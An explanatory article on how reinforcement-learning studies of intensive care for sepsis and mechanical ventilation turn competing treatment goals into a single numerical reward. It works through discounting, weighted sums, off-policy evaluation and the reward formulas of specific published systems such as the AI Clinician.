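# How intensive care treatment goals are combined into a single reward for reinforcement learning

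## What goals compete at the intensive care bedside, and why does the software need one number?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that maximise its total numerical reward over time. Researchers have applied it to intensive care unit (ICU) records since the 2010s, in the hope of giving clinicians better advice on treatment. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 such studies from 2010 to October 2019, 16 of them about drug dosing. The designers of each study had to express how well a patient's care had gone as a single number, the reward. However, ICU clinicians have several goals for a patient at once, and a treatment that serves one often works against another. Such conflicts are common in sepsis and mechanical ventilation, the subjects of much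 of the RL work.

### Sepsis: fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection. In the international treatment guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) estimate that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. In septic shock, blood pressure also drops and the organs receive too little blood. *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department* gives the usual working definition, which has two criteria. The patient needs a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or above. Lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are under stress, also stays above 2 mmol/L despite adequate fluid. Mortality from septic shock often exceeds 40%.

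Treatment usually starts with fluid into a vein. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 millilitres of salt solution per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, which is 2.1 litres for someone of 70 kg. Too little fluid leaves the organs short of blood, but too much can prolong ventilation, worsen kidney injury and raise mortality. Prescott and colleagues cite an observational study of 612 US hospitals in which patients who received around 4 litres died less often than those who received around 1.6 or around 6.1. Because the study was observational, it cannot rule out that the sickest patients simply got the most fluid. A randomised trial in Zambia supports the worry about excess fluid, at least where ventilators are scarce. Patients under a resuscitation protocol received a median of 3.5 litres in six hours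 and 48.1% of them died, while those under usual care received 2.0 litres and 33% died.

If blood pressure stays low, clinicians add a vasopressor, normally norepinephrine. Below a mean pressure of roughly 60 mmHg, blood flow to the organs falls with the pressure, so too small a dose leaves them short of blood, but a larger dose has its own harms. In a trial that compared a target of 65–70 mmHg with one of 80–85, mortality did not differ, but the higher target brought more atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Among patients with long-standing high blood pressure, the higher target also cut the need for dialysis by 10.5 percentage points. For those patients, survival was about the same with either target, and the choice was partly between protecting the kidneys and avoiding heart rhythm problems. Adding a second drug, vasopressin, probably reduces atrial fibrillation by about a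 third but possibly nearly triples digital ischaemia (loss of blood supply to fingers or toes), though both confidence intervals include no effect.

The two treatments also substitute for each other, since a team that gives less fluid will often need more vasopressor. Four trials with 3,320 patients compared generous with sparing fluid after the initial dose, and the pooled risk of death was the same (risk ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10).

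### Ventilation: breath size, pressure, oxygen and the way off the machine

A mechanical ventilator pushes air through a tube in the windpipe of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Among other things, clinicians set the tidal volume, which is the size of each breath, and the positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), which is the pressure that remains in the lungs after the patient breathes out. They also set the FiO2, the fraction of oxygen in the gas, which is 0.21 in room air and 1.0 in pure oxygen.

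A ventilator can damage the lungs. *Ventilator-induced lung injury* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the damage to overstretching, to air sacs that collapse and reopen with every breath, and to the inflammation that follows. The danger is greatest in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which fluid and collapse leave only a small part of the lung open to air. Clinicians call this part the "baby lung", and a breath of ordinary size overfills it. *Ventilator-Induced Lung Injury* (Merola, Vargas and Battaglini, 2025) describes the ARDS Network trial that confirmed the danger of large breaths. Mortality was about 40% with breaths of 12 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight and 31% with breaths of 6 millilitres per kilogram.

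Small breaths clear less carbon dioxide and may leave the blood short of oxygen. If the team raises the breathing rate to compensate, the lungs absorb more energy per minute, which may undo some of the protection that small breaths give. Many clinicians therefore also watch the driving pressure, which is the tidal volume divided by compliance, a measure of how easily the lungs and chest expand. Driving pressures below 15 cmH2O are associated with better survival in ARDS.

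Too little PEEP lets air sacs collapse, and too much overstretches those already open. The same setting can help one patient and harm another, because some lungs have a lot of collapsed tissue to reopen and others have hardly any.

Trials have struggled to find a best oxygen level, even though oxygen looks like the simplest of the settings. Martin, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative oxygen therapy in mechanically ventilated critically ill adult patients*, randomised 16,500 patients in 97 British ICUs either to the least oxygen that kept blood saturation at 90% or to usual care. By 90 days, 35.4% of patients assigned to less oxygen had died, compared with 34.9% of those assigned to usual care. After adjustment, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.7 percentage points fewer deaths with less oxygen to 2.0 more.

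Most ventilated patients also need sedation at some stage. It calms patients who fight the ventilator and prevents violent breathing efforts that injure the lung. But sedation deep enough to suppress all breathing effort lets the breathing muscles waste, which keeps the patient on the ventilator longer.

To wean a patient off the ventilator, the team has to decide when to remove the breathing tube (extubation). They usually test readiness first with a spontaneous breathing trial, in which the patient breathes for about half an hour with little or no help from the ventilator. If the patient cannot cope after the tube is removed, it has to be put back in. *Reintubation in the ICU* reports that extubation fails in about 10–20% of critically ill adults. *Incidence and outcomes of extubation failure in mechanically ventilated patients with cirrhosis* cites an earlier study in which 29% of patients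 died in hospital after a failed extubation, compared with 10% after a successful one. Patients whose extubation fails tend to be sicker to begin with, so early removal of the tube cannot explain the whole difference. Leaving the tube in too long also carries risks, and *Sex-specific differences in risk factors and outcomes for long-term mechanical ventilation* lists pneumonia, muscle weakness and psychological distress among them. Many trials combine survival and time on the ventilator into one measure, ventilator-free days, which is the number of days a patient is alive and off the ventilator within a fixed period.

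### One patient over three time steps

Liu and colleagues match the terms of RL to intensive care. The *state* is the patient's recorded condition, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. An *action* is a treatment. The *reward* is a number the program receives after an action, or at the end of the stay, that measures how good the result was. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the treatment in each state, much like a clinical protocol but with far more branches.

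In an invented example, designers divide the record of a patient with septic shock into four-hour steps. They give an *intermediate reward* of +1 for each step in which lactate falls and −1 for each step in which it rises. At the end, they replace the lactate reward with a *terminal reward* of +15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies.

| Step | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
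| 1 | Mean pressure 52 mmHg, lactate 4.0 mmol/L | 500 mL fluid, no norepinephrine | −1 (lactate rises to 4.6) |
| 2 | Mean pressure 56, lactate 4.6 | 500 mL fluid, norepinephrine started | +1 (lactate falls to 3.1) |
| 3 | Mean pressure 66, lactate 3.1 | No fluid, norepinephrine continued | +15 (patient survives) |

The *return* is the total of the rewards, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor*, written γ, between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9:

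return = −1 + (0.9 × 1) + (0.9² × 15) = 12.05

Had the patient died at the last step, the return would have been −12.25.

Choosing the discount factor γ involves a judgment about how much a delayed death should count. At γ = 0.9, the 15-point penalty for a death shrinks to 5.2 points if the death comes ten steps (40 hours) later, so a program can improve its score by merely postponing a death. At γ = 0.99, the penalty shrinks only to 13.6 points.

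A program cannot know the return in advance, so it uses an average. The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the expected return if the clinician takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. Suppose that with the first action in the table 80% of such patients survive and 20% die, with the same lactate pattern in both groups. The Q-value is 0.8 × 12.05 + 0.2 × (−12.25) = 7.19. Now suppose that giving norepinephrine from the start makes lactate fall in the first step as well, but that only 75% survive. The two possible returns become 14.05 and −10.25, and the Q-value is 7.98. The program would recommend early norepinephrine, although by these made-up figures five more patients in every hundred would die. The calculation is correct, but the designers gave a better lactate reading enough weight in the reward to outweigh the extra deaths.

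Many RL algorithms find Q-values by working backwards. They set an action's Q-value to the immediate reward plus γ times the *highest* Q-value in the next state, and repeat this over the whole data set until the values settle. The best policy is then to take the action with the highest Q-value in each patient state.

### Records in place of experiments

A program can learn a board game by losing thousands of times and improving from its mistakes, but no hospital could let one practise doses on patients that way. ICU studies therefore mostly use *offline RL*, which learns only from past records.

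Researchers also use records because trials leave many treatment questions unanswered. Liu and colleagues report that only 9% of treatment recommendations in the ICU rest on randomised trials, that most trials in critical care find no benefit, and that many ICU patients are too ill to enter one. Monitors and laboratories produce dense data on every patient, but the records cover only the treatments clinicians actually gave. If clinicians seldom gave a particular dose, the program may assign it a Q-value that is far too high, because it has few outcomes with which to correct the estimate.

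The same gap makes it hard to judge the finished policy. *Off-policy evaluation* (OPE) uses past records to estimate how well a policy that nobody has used would have done. One family of methods reweights patients. If clinicians chose the policy's preferred action half the time at every step, then over three steps a patient who received it every time counts as 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patients. Over three days of four-hour steps, which is 18 choices, such a patient would count as 262,144. A few unusual records can then determine the whole estimate.

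Other methods rely on a model of how patients change from one state to the next. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Weng and co-workers, who sought hourly blood glucose targets for 5,565 patients with sepsis. The researchers learned a value for each combination of patient state and glucose range, then found in separate data that mortality was lower at higher values. They used this relationship to estimate mortality for patients simulated under the learned policy. The estimate was 24.7% at 90 days, compared with 31% in the actual records. It assumes that the simulation was right and that glucose control caused the better outcomes it accompanied, and the records could not confirm either assumption.

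Off-policy evaluation usually estimates a policy's return, which reflects the designers' judgment of which goals matter. A policy can therefore score well on a reward that most clinicians would reject. Separate estimates of deaths and complications can help readers notice when this happens.

### The weighted sum and its prices

The standard way to put several goals into one reward is to multiply each by a *weight* and add them up:

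r = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + ... + wn rn

Here r1 to rn are scores on the separate goals, such as survival, kidney function or hours off the ventilator, and w1 to wn are their weights. Combining goals into one number, by this sum or another formula, is called *scalarisation*.

If two goals have weights w1 and w2, gaining one unit of the first offsets losing w1/w2 units of the second. The ratio of the weights is thus an exchange rate between the goals. If the designers multiply every weight by ten, all Q-values grow tenfold but the best policy doesn't change, so only the ratios matter. Weng and co-workers gave +100 for survival and −100 for death, while another team in the same review, Wang and colleagues, gave +15 and −15 for their medication recommender. The two rewards express the same preference, except that the first counted survival at 90 days and the second at hospital discharge. The size of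 these numbers starts to matter when the reward includes a second goal.

Consider two treatments. With A, 80% of patients survive and 30% have a serious complication. With B, 78% survive and 15% have one. Let the score be survival minus w times complications:

- A scores 0.80 − 0.30w
- B scores 0.78 − 0.15w

A and B score equally when 0.02 = 0.15w, or w ≈ 0.133. The program recommends A below that weight and B above it. In 100 patients, A saves two more lives than B but causes 15 more complications, so at this weight one death counts as much as 7.5 complications. Designers who would accept ten complications to prevent a death should set w at 0.1, and the program will recommend A. Given the same medical facts, designers who would accept only five should set w at 0.2, and the program will recommend B.

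Leaving complications out does not avoid the problem, because it sets w to zero. The program would then choose A even if every patient on it had a complication. A reward can also contain trade-offs that nobody meant to set. In the lactate example, a fall in the first step instead of a rise was worth 2 points, and survival instead of death was worth 24.3 after discounting. A better first lactate reading therefore counted as much as about eight percentage points of survival. No one wrote that figure down; it followed from the values 1, 15 and 0.9, each of which looks harmless by itself.

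*Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that gives +1 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −1 if not, plus intermediate rewards for improvements in driving pressure and in APACHE II, a score of how ill a patient is. With this type of reward, the length of stay can change how much the intermediate rewards count relative to survival. For example, if the terminal reward is ±1 and each four-hour step can earn 0.05, the intermediate rewards could add up to 3 points over ten days without discounting, which is more than the 2-point difference between survival and death.

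The weighted sum also trades one goal against another at a fixed rate. The tenth complication lowers the reward by as much as the first, and an hour off the ventilator raises it by the same amount for a patient of 30 as for one of 85. Designers can write more complicated formulas, but someone then has to choose more numbers.

### Why a clinician can leave the rate unstated

The algorithm needs a single scale because it must pick the highest-valued action in the next state before it can value the current one, and it repeats this for every state in the data. It can rank 7.98 above 7.19, but it cannot rank "80% survival, 30% complications" against "78% survival, 15% complications" until someone supplies the weight w. Some methods postpone that choice by keeping the whole Pareto frontier, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. Someone must still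 choose among them, because a patient can receive only one treatment at a time.

In this respect, the task is easier for a doctor at the bedside, who compares a few options for one person, can ask the patient or family what they would find worse, and can change course an hour later. Choosing B over A implies only that one death counts for less than 7.5 complications, and the doctor never has to work that out.

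The guideline panel also compared benefits and harms without giving them numerical weights. For most questions, Prescott and colleagues relied mainly on the balance of desirable and undesirable effects, which they judged in words such as "trivial" or "probably favors". On whether to give fluid generously or sparingly, they found the effects trivial either way, considered cost, fairness and what patients and clinicians would accept, and suggested either approach depending on the patient and the hospital. They handled oxygen targets the same way. When the panel does prefer one option, most of its recommendations are conditional, which it defines as meaning that most patients would want the treatment but a substantial proportion would not.

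A recommendation needed the agreement of at least 80% of the voting panelists, but panelists can agree on a recommendation while weighing deaths against complications quite differently. If one member thinks a death is as bad as five complications and another thinks it is as bad as two, both choose B over A, and the vote is unanimous. But if they compare two other treatments, one of which saves two more lives and causes six more complications, the first member chooses that treatment and the second does not. Software trained on a reward has to use the same weight for both choices, so its designers would have to side with one member or the other before the second choice came up.

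## How do sepsis studies turn their aims into one reward?

Most sepsis studies build their reward around survival, and some use survival alone. Others add points when organ function improves or subtract points for high drug doses, and a few recent studies leave survival out. The rules of a game supply its score, but healthcare has no such natural signal, as Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup point out in *Reward the Reward Designer*, so each team has had to write its own reward.

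### Survival at 90 days: the AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described the best-known of these systems in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 ICU admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of patients at a Boston teaching hospital, and tested it on another 79,073 admissions from 128 US hospitals. Each record covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, in four-hour steps. They grouped similar sets of measurements into 750 patient states, and in each state the system chose one of five fluid doses and one of five vasopressor doses.

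| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min of norepinephrine or equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The grid has 25 combinations, but the program could recommend only those that clinicians had used reasonably often in similar patients.

The reward is zero until the last step of the record, when it is +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after ICU admission and −100 if not. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final reward in a full 18-step record counts for 84 points at the start. A death in the second week counts the same as one in the twelfth, because the reward comes at the end of the record rather than on the day of death.

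On average, the program advised less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians had given. Patients in the test hospitals received a vasopressor 17% of the time, and would have received one 30% of the time if clinicians had followed the advice. When a clinician's vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower in 75% of cases. Off-policy evaluation estimated a return of 84.5 for the program's policy and 56.9 for the clinicians', on a scale from −100 to +100. These returns are not survival percentages. Critics later disputed both the estimate and the advice.

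Some of those critics wanted the reward to include short-term goals, such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that long-term survival is what matters to patients, and that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can still increase deaths. They added that experienced clinicians often warn their juniors against "making the numbers look good". Their evidence is stronger for oxygen than for blood pressure. For oxygen, they cite the ARDS Network trial, in which larger breaths led to more deaths. For blood pressure, one of the trials they cite compared 65–70 with 80–85 mmHg and found no difference in mortality.

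This reward is +100 both for a patient who walks home and for one who survives with failed kidneys and amputated fingers. Ignoring the condition of survivors matters especially for this policy because it recommends more vasopressor, which can cut off the blood supply to the fingers, toes and gut. That harm, like fluid overload, lowers the return only if the patient dies of it.

Patients' wishes affect only which records are used. When a family and a medical team decide to stop life support, the patient may die without any error in dosing. Komorowski and colleagues therefore excluded patients who had received vasopressors, had come off them by the end of the record and had died within a day. This keeps those deaths from distorting what the program learns about dosing, but the reward still does not account for what a patient wanted.

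### Adding changes in SOFA and lactate

A single reward at the end of a stay gives a program little to learn from. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues used one in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), giving +15 for patients who survived and −15 for those who died in hospital. They noted that this could make training slow. Six months later, largely the same team added a reward at every step in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017). Both studies used data from 17,898 patients in MIMIC-III and a five-by-five grid of doses like the AI Clinician's.

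The new reward combines lactate with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, so that 24 is the worst possible score. For every step before the last, the formula is:

r = C0 × (1 if SOFA is unchanged and above zero, otherwise 0) + C1 × (change in SOFA) + C2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The constants are C0 = −0.025, C1 = −0.125 and C2 = −2. Tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged but compresses large ones towards 1 or −1, so the lactate term adds or subtracts at most 2 points. The reward at the last step is +15 if the patient survived the ICU stay and −15 if not.

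Take an invented patient whose SOFA score falls from 9 to 8 over four hours while lactate falls from 4.0 to 3.2 mmol/L:

r = 0 + (−0.125 × −1) + (−2 × tanh(−0.8)) = 0.125 + 1.328 = 1.453

Lactate accounts for over 90% of the reward. If SOFA had risen from 9 to 19 over the four hours with the same fall in lactate, the reward would still have been positive, at 0.08, although few clinicians would consider that a good result.

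Raghu and colleagues chose SOFA and lactate as the best indicators of a patient's health. They tried several sets of constants and chose these so that the intermediate rewards would not outweigh the terminal one. They capped the lactate term because the largest changes in lactate were far larger than average. These reasons all concern the size of the intermediate rewards relative to the reward for survival, and do not establish how much weight lactate should have relative to organ failure.

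The cap also applies to each step and not to the total, so a patient can gain reward even when lactate ends where it began. For example, if lactate rises by 3 mmol/L in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next three, the lactate term subtracts 1.99 points for the rise and adds 1.52 for each fall. Ignoring discounting, the net gain is 2.58 points, compared with zero for a patient whose lactate never changed.

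SOFA also depends partly on treatment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the cardiovascular part of the score takes account of the vasopressor dose. Under the standard scoring, a patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets 1 point for circulation, while a patient on a low dose of norepinephrine gets 3. Starting the drug can therefore lower the 2017 reward by a quarter of a point, which amounts to a small penalty on vasopressors even though the formula has no term for them.

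The learned policy used vasopressors sparingly, much as clinicians did, whereas the AI Clinician recommended more of them. The two systems also differ in their algorithms and in how they represent patients, so comparing them cannot show that the reward caused the difference.

Later designers kept the general formula, sometimes with other numbers. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a reward that subtracts 0.1 for every point of the current SOFA score and 1 for every point by which the score rises. The lactate constant is still −2, and the terminal reward is ±25. (As printed, the lactate term subtracts a value from itself, presumably by mistake.) The two sets of constants agree on the patient above but disagree on one whose organs worsen while lactate improves:

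| Invented step | 2017 constants | 2022 constants |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA 9 to 8, lactate 4.0 to 3.2 | +1.45 | +1.43 |
| SOFA 8 to 10, lactate 4.0 to 3.2 | +1.08 | −1.47 |

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses the 2017 constants unchanged and adds a fixed penalty of 10 points for violating sepsis guidelines. The penalty is meant to discourage clinically implausible actions, but it is large relative to the 30-point difference between survival and death. If we ignore the intermediate rewards and a final cap on the total, a treatment that breaks a guideline must raise the chance of survival by more than 33 percentage points to offset the penalty. No treatment could do that for a patient who already has an 80% chance of surviving.

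### A predicted risk of death at every step

Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, gave the program more frequent feedback in another way. They trained a separate model to predict each patient's risk of dying in hospital and used the log odds of that risk as a penalty at every four-hour step. For a risk p, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, −1.39 at 20% and −2.20 at 10%. The program looks five steps (20 hours) ahead and chooses fluid, vasopressors, sedation and ventilation to keep the total penalty low.

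The team adopted this cost because clinical colleagues recommended it, and noted that relatively little clinical literature discusses what to optimise in sepsis. Choosing a reward was easier for HIV, which they studied in the same paper. Clinicians usually judge HIV treatment by the amount of virus in the blood and the number of CD4 immune cells, and the team could reuse an earlier reward that gave these measures, on a logarithmic scale, weights of 0.7 and 0.6.

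Using log odds makes the value of a given reduction in risk depend on the patient's starting risk. Cutting a patient's risk of death from 2% to 1% lowers the log odds by 0.70, while cutting it from 50% to 40% lowers them by only 0.41. Yet in 100 patients, the first cut saves one life and the second saves ten.

The cost also depends on how good the prediction is. If a measurement predicts death without causing it, a treatment that corrects the measurement would lower the cost without helping the patient. Disability, ischaemia and fluid overload affect the cost only to the extent that they help predict death in hospital, and patients' wishes don't affect it at all. Parbhoo and colleagues treat the cost as provisional and expect experts to refine it.

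### Rewards for particular drugs

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing*, set two objectives for patients with septic shock: survival, and vasopressor doses that stay within a limit. Some of them also worked on OVISS, an RL study of when to start vasopressin. Their reward is +10 for survival and −10 for death, plus this amount at every step:

−0.1 × (vasopressin + 2 × norepinephrine − 1)

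Vasopressin counts as 1 if the patient receives it and 0 if not, and norepinephrine counts as its dose in µg/kg/min, up to 0.5. A patient on neither drug earns 0.1 points per step, and a patient on vasopressin and the maximum dose of norepinephrine loses 0.1. The authors call the term a penalty, but it adds points at every step for patients on low doses. Over 100 steps without discounting, the 0.2-point difference between these two patients adds up to 20 points, the same as the difference between survival and death.

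A penalty on doses comes closer to accounting for ischaemia than a reward for survival alone. However, the penalty depends on the dose rather than any injury, so a patient who loses fingers on a moderate dose scores better than an unharmed patient on a high one. The formula has no term for fluid overload, disability or what the patient would have wanted.

The penalty did not reliably limit how often the program recommended vasopressin either. Clinicians had given vasopressin 38.8% of the time, while a version of the program that decided only about vasopressin recommended it 79.8% of the time. Other versions, which differed in their algorithms and in how they could adjust norepinephrine, recommended it from 12.4% to 100% of the time. All the versions used the same reward, so their recommendations depended on much more than the reward.

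In *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023) studied corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation, in 3,051 ICU admissions from Amsterdam. For each day, the program chose either no corticosteroid or one of four dose ranges, the highest being over 300 mg of hydrocortisone or its equivalent. The team aimed to minimise mortality, so the reward depended only on death in the ICU. In the test data, the program chose no corticosteroid on 62% of ICU days, compared with 52% for the clinicians.

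A reward based only on survival leaves out a major reason for giving corticosteroids, which is to end shock sooner. Several trials have found that they do this, but the results on survival conflict. The program gets no credit when a patient comes off vasopressors two days earlier, and no penalty for side effects unless they are fatal. Bologheanu and colleagues suggest this reward as one possible explanation for why the program recommended the drug sparingly. They also point out that doctors have tended to reserve corticosteroids for the sickest patients. The drug is therefore associated with death in the records, which may have biased the program towards withholding it.

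The team could not tell which patients had died after a decision to withdraw life support, because anonymisation had removed the clinical notes. Those deaths count as treatment failures in the reward, even if the patient had asked for care to stop.

### Rewards without a survival term

Some studies still base the reward only on survival. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), for example, describes a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death. But several designs from 2025 and 2026 replace survival with a measure of the patient's condition.

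*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) sets the reward at every step to 1 divided by the SOFA score, so a one-point improvement counts most in the healthiest patients. A fall in SOFA from 2 to 1 raises the reward by 0.5, while a fall from 12 to 11 raises it by less than 0.008, although a patient at 12 is in far greater danger. There is no terminal reward, so a death removes only the rewards that the patient would have earned by living longer, and these are smallest for the sickest patients.

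SOFA also moves in whole points, so it can miss small changes. *TECM* (2025), a study of heparin in surgical sepsis, objects to the field's reliance on such discrete measures. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) uses a smoothed SOFA score that changes gradually, along with a penalty for vasopressors. It also sets a safety limit on lactate, whereas the 2017 reward added lactate to the sum. The limit is meant to keep the program away from unstable conditions that the reward does not fully capture. A strict limit would prevent a large improvement in SOFA from making up for a dangerous lactate level, which could happen in a weighted sum.

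Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, had a large language model select the measurements and write the reward as computer code, and asked clinicians to check the selection. Another 2026 study, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, takes its objective from clinical notes. The *medR* reward for each step has the form:

r = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × (cost of treatment)

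Φ is a health score that rises as the chosen measurements approach normal. It gives less weight to old measurements, since a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is weak evidence of the patient's current condition. It also shrinks over time to discourage needlessly long stays. The constant λ sets how much weight the burden of treatment gets relative to better health.

When the program adds up these rewards with the usual discounting, each health score from the middle of the stay is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The return is the discounted final health score minus the initial score and the discounted penalties for treatment. A bad day in the middle of the stay lowers the return only if it leads to more treatment or a worse final state.

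Researchers normally add the difference in Φ to an existing reward, such as ±15 for survival, to help the program learn. The program then gets feedback at every step, and the best policy provably stays the same. The lactate term in the 2017 reward has a different form and no such guarantee. Xu and colleagues keep the difference in Φ but drop the survival reward, so the health score becomes the goal. They argue that survival alone does not define good care, because a program might achieve it through aggressive treatment, which they call a "Pyrrhic victory". They still use survival, together with stable SOFA scores, to choose among the candidate rewards that the language model writes. The formula does not include the patient's later disability or wishes.

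### Should survival be the only goal?

The main argument for a survival reward is that death is objective. Hospitals can record it without agreeing on a severity score, and no choice of dose can improve the recorded outcome unless the patient survives. Rewards based on measurements are easier to earn without helping the patient. Xu and colleagues warn that giving a point for keeping mean blood pressure between 70 and 80 mmHg would encourage any action that directly raises the pressure, whether or not the patient gets better. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) likewise describes binary survival rewards as simpler and less likely to be misspecified than those based on SOFA.

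Measurements may also be poor guides to survival. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, point out that the indicators in sepsis guidelines reflect current practice, which may be far from the best, and short-term effects, which may not track mortality. They used a model to search the records of 14,012 patients for the factors that mattered most for death, and found oxygen pressure in the blood and clotting time rather than blood pressure or lactate. Nearly everyone agrees that survival matters, and designers who reward only survival don't have to justify a weight for each measurement.

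Researchers must decide which deaths to count. Raghu and colleagues chose deaths in hospital over deaths within 90 days, because many things outside the records can affect a patient over three months. Xu and colleagues used deaths in the ICU for the survival rewards in their comparisons. They argue that a program should be judged only on what it can control, and that one penalised for a death 60 days after discharge might wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging patients is a mistake. But a reward based only on ICU deaths gives no credit for preventing later ones. Among the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III admissions, mortality was 7.4% in the ICU, 11.3% in hospital and 18.9% at 90 days. Using 90-day mortality instead of hospital mortality would change the reward from positive to negative for about 1,300 of the 17,083 admissions.

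The usual technical objection to rewarding only the final outcome is that the feedback is sparse. The AI Clinician's records averaged about 14 steps, each with a pair of doses, so one outcome had to be used to judge all of those choices, and a patient may survive despite several poor ones. A program needs more data to learn from such a reward, and off-policy estimates of its policy vary more. Age, other illnesses and the infection itself also influence who dies, often more than the choice between two reasonable doses.

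The choice of dose may matter little for survival. In trials, mortality was about the same with generous and sparing fluid, and with higher and lower blood pressure targets. Komorowski and colleagues think individual patients probably need different targets, and an average can hide such differences. But if ordinary changes in dose have little effect on survival for most patients, a program trained only on survival has very little to learn from, and its advice may largely reflect which patients were sicker to begin with. Rates of heart rhythm problems and dialysis did differ between the blood pressure targets, but a reward based only on survival doesn't count them.

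It also gives the same credit for a survivor who returns to work as for one who never again lives independently. Many patients would care greatly about this difference, and some would refuse treatment that offered only the second outcome. Even if designers agreed on how much weight to give it, they could not easily add it to the reward, because ICU databases record treatment in detail, and sometimes dates of death, but very little about how patients lived afterwards.

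## How do ventilation studies turn their aims into one reward?

ICU databases record little about how survivors live afterwards, but they record how long each patient needed a ventilator. Designers of ventilation rewards can therefore count time on the ventilator as well as deaths, but if they count both, they must decide how much weight to give each. A weaning program from 2017 leaves deaths out of its reward. VentAI and DeepVent, which advise on ventilator settings, reward survival but not a shorter time on the ventilator. IntelliLung, a European project, combines survival and ventilator time in one measure, ventilator-free days (VFD).

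### Weaning: an earlier extubation or a safer one

Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, built a program that decides every ten minutes whether a patient should be on the ventilator and which of four levels of sedation to give. They trained it on 1,800 admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on another 664. Their reward has one part for vital signs and another for time on the ventilator and reintubation. The part for vital signs is:

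C1 × Σ [S(v − vmin) − S(v − vmax) + ½] − C2 × max(0, |change in v| / v − 0.2)

Here v is a vital sign and vmin and vmax are the limits of its desired range. S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes ½ at x = 0. A vital sign earns most when it is well inside its range, and the C2 term subtracts something when it changes by more than 20% from one measurement to the next. The other five constants depend on the ventilator:

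| What happens in a ten-minute step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The patient comes off the ventilator | +C3 |
| The patient stays off | +C4 |
| The patient is off but misses an extubation criterion | −C5 for each one missed |
| The patient stays on | +C6 (a negative number, since the text describes a penalty) |
| The patient goes back on | −C7 |

Clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital supplied the limits. For extubation, they wanted PEEP of 8 cmH2O or less, blood oxygen saturation of at least 88%, and no more than 50% oxygen in the inhaled gas. For stability, they wanted a breathing rate of at most 30, a heart rate of at most 130, and a blood pH of at least 7.3.

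How much each vital sign counts depends on its units as well as on the clinicians' limits. If the measurements enter the formula in their usual units, a rise in heart rate from 125 to 135 lowers the reward by 0.99 × C1. A fall in pH from 7.4 to 7.1, which is severe acidosis, lowers it by only about 0.07 × C1, because S barely changes over a difference of 0.3. The rise in heart rate would then count about 13 times as much as the far more dangerous fall in pH. Rescaling the measurements first would change that ratio, so the choice of scale would act as another set of weights.

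Prasad and colleagues give no values for C1 to C7, although how much risk the program takes depends on them. For a patient whose extubation fails, C3 is added twice, once for each time the tube comes out, and C7 is subtracted once. A failed extubation would therefore raise the total unless C7 is larger than C3 or the penalty for the extra hours on the ventilator is large enough.

The constants also determine how long the program should wait before it recommends extubation. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each hour on the ventilator and 100 points in total for a failed extubation. Waiting another 12 hours is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of failure by more than 12 percentage points. Only about 10–20% of extubations fail, so for many patients no delay could lower the risk that much. If the penalty for failure is 300 points, the reduction only has to exceed 4 percentage points.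 Clinicians disagree about how large a reduction in risk justifies a longer wait, and Prasad and colleagues note that there is little agreement in the literature on the best way to wean.

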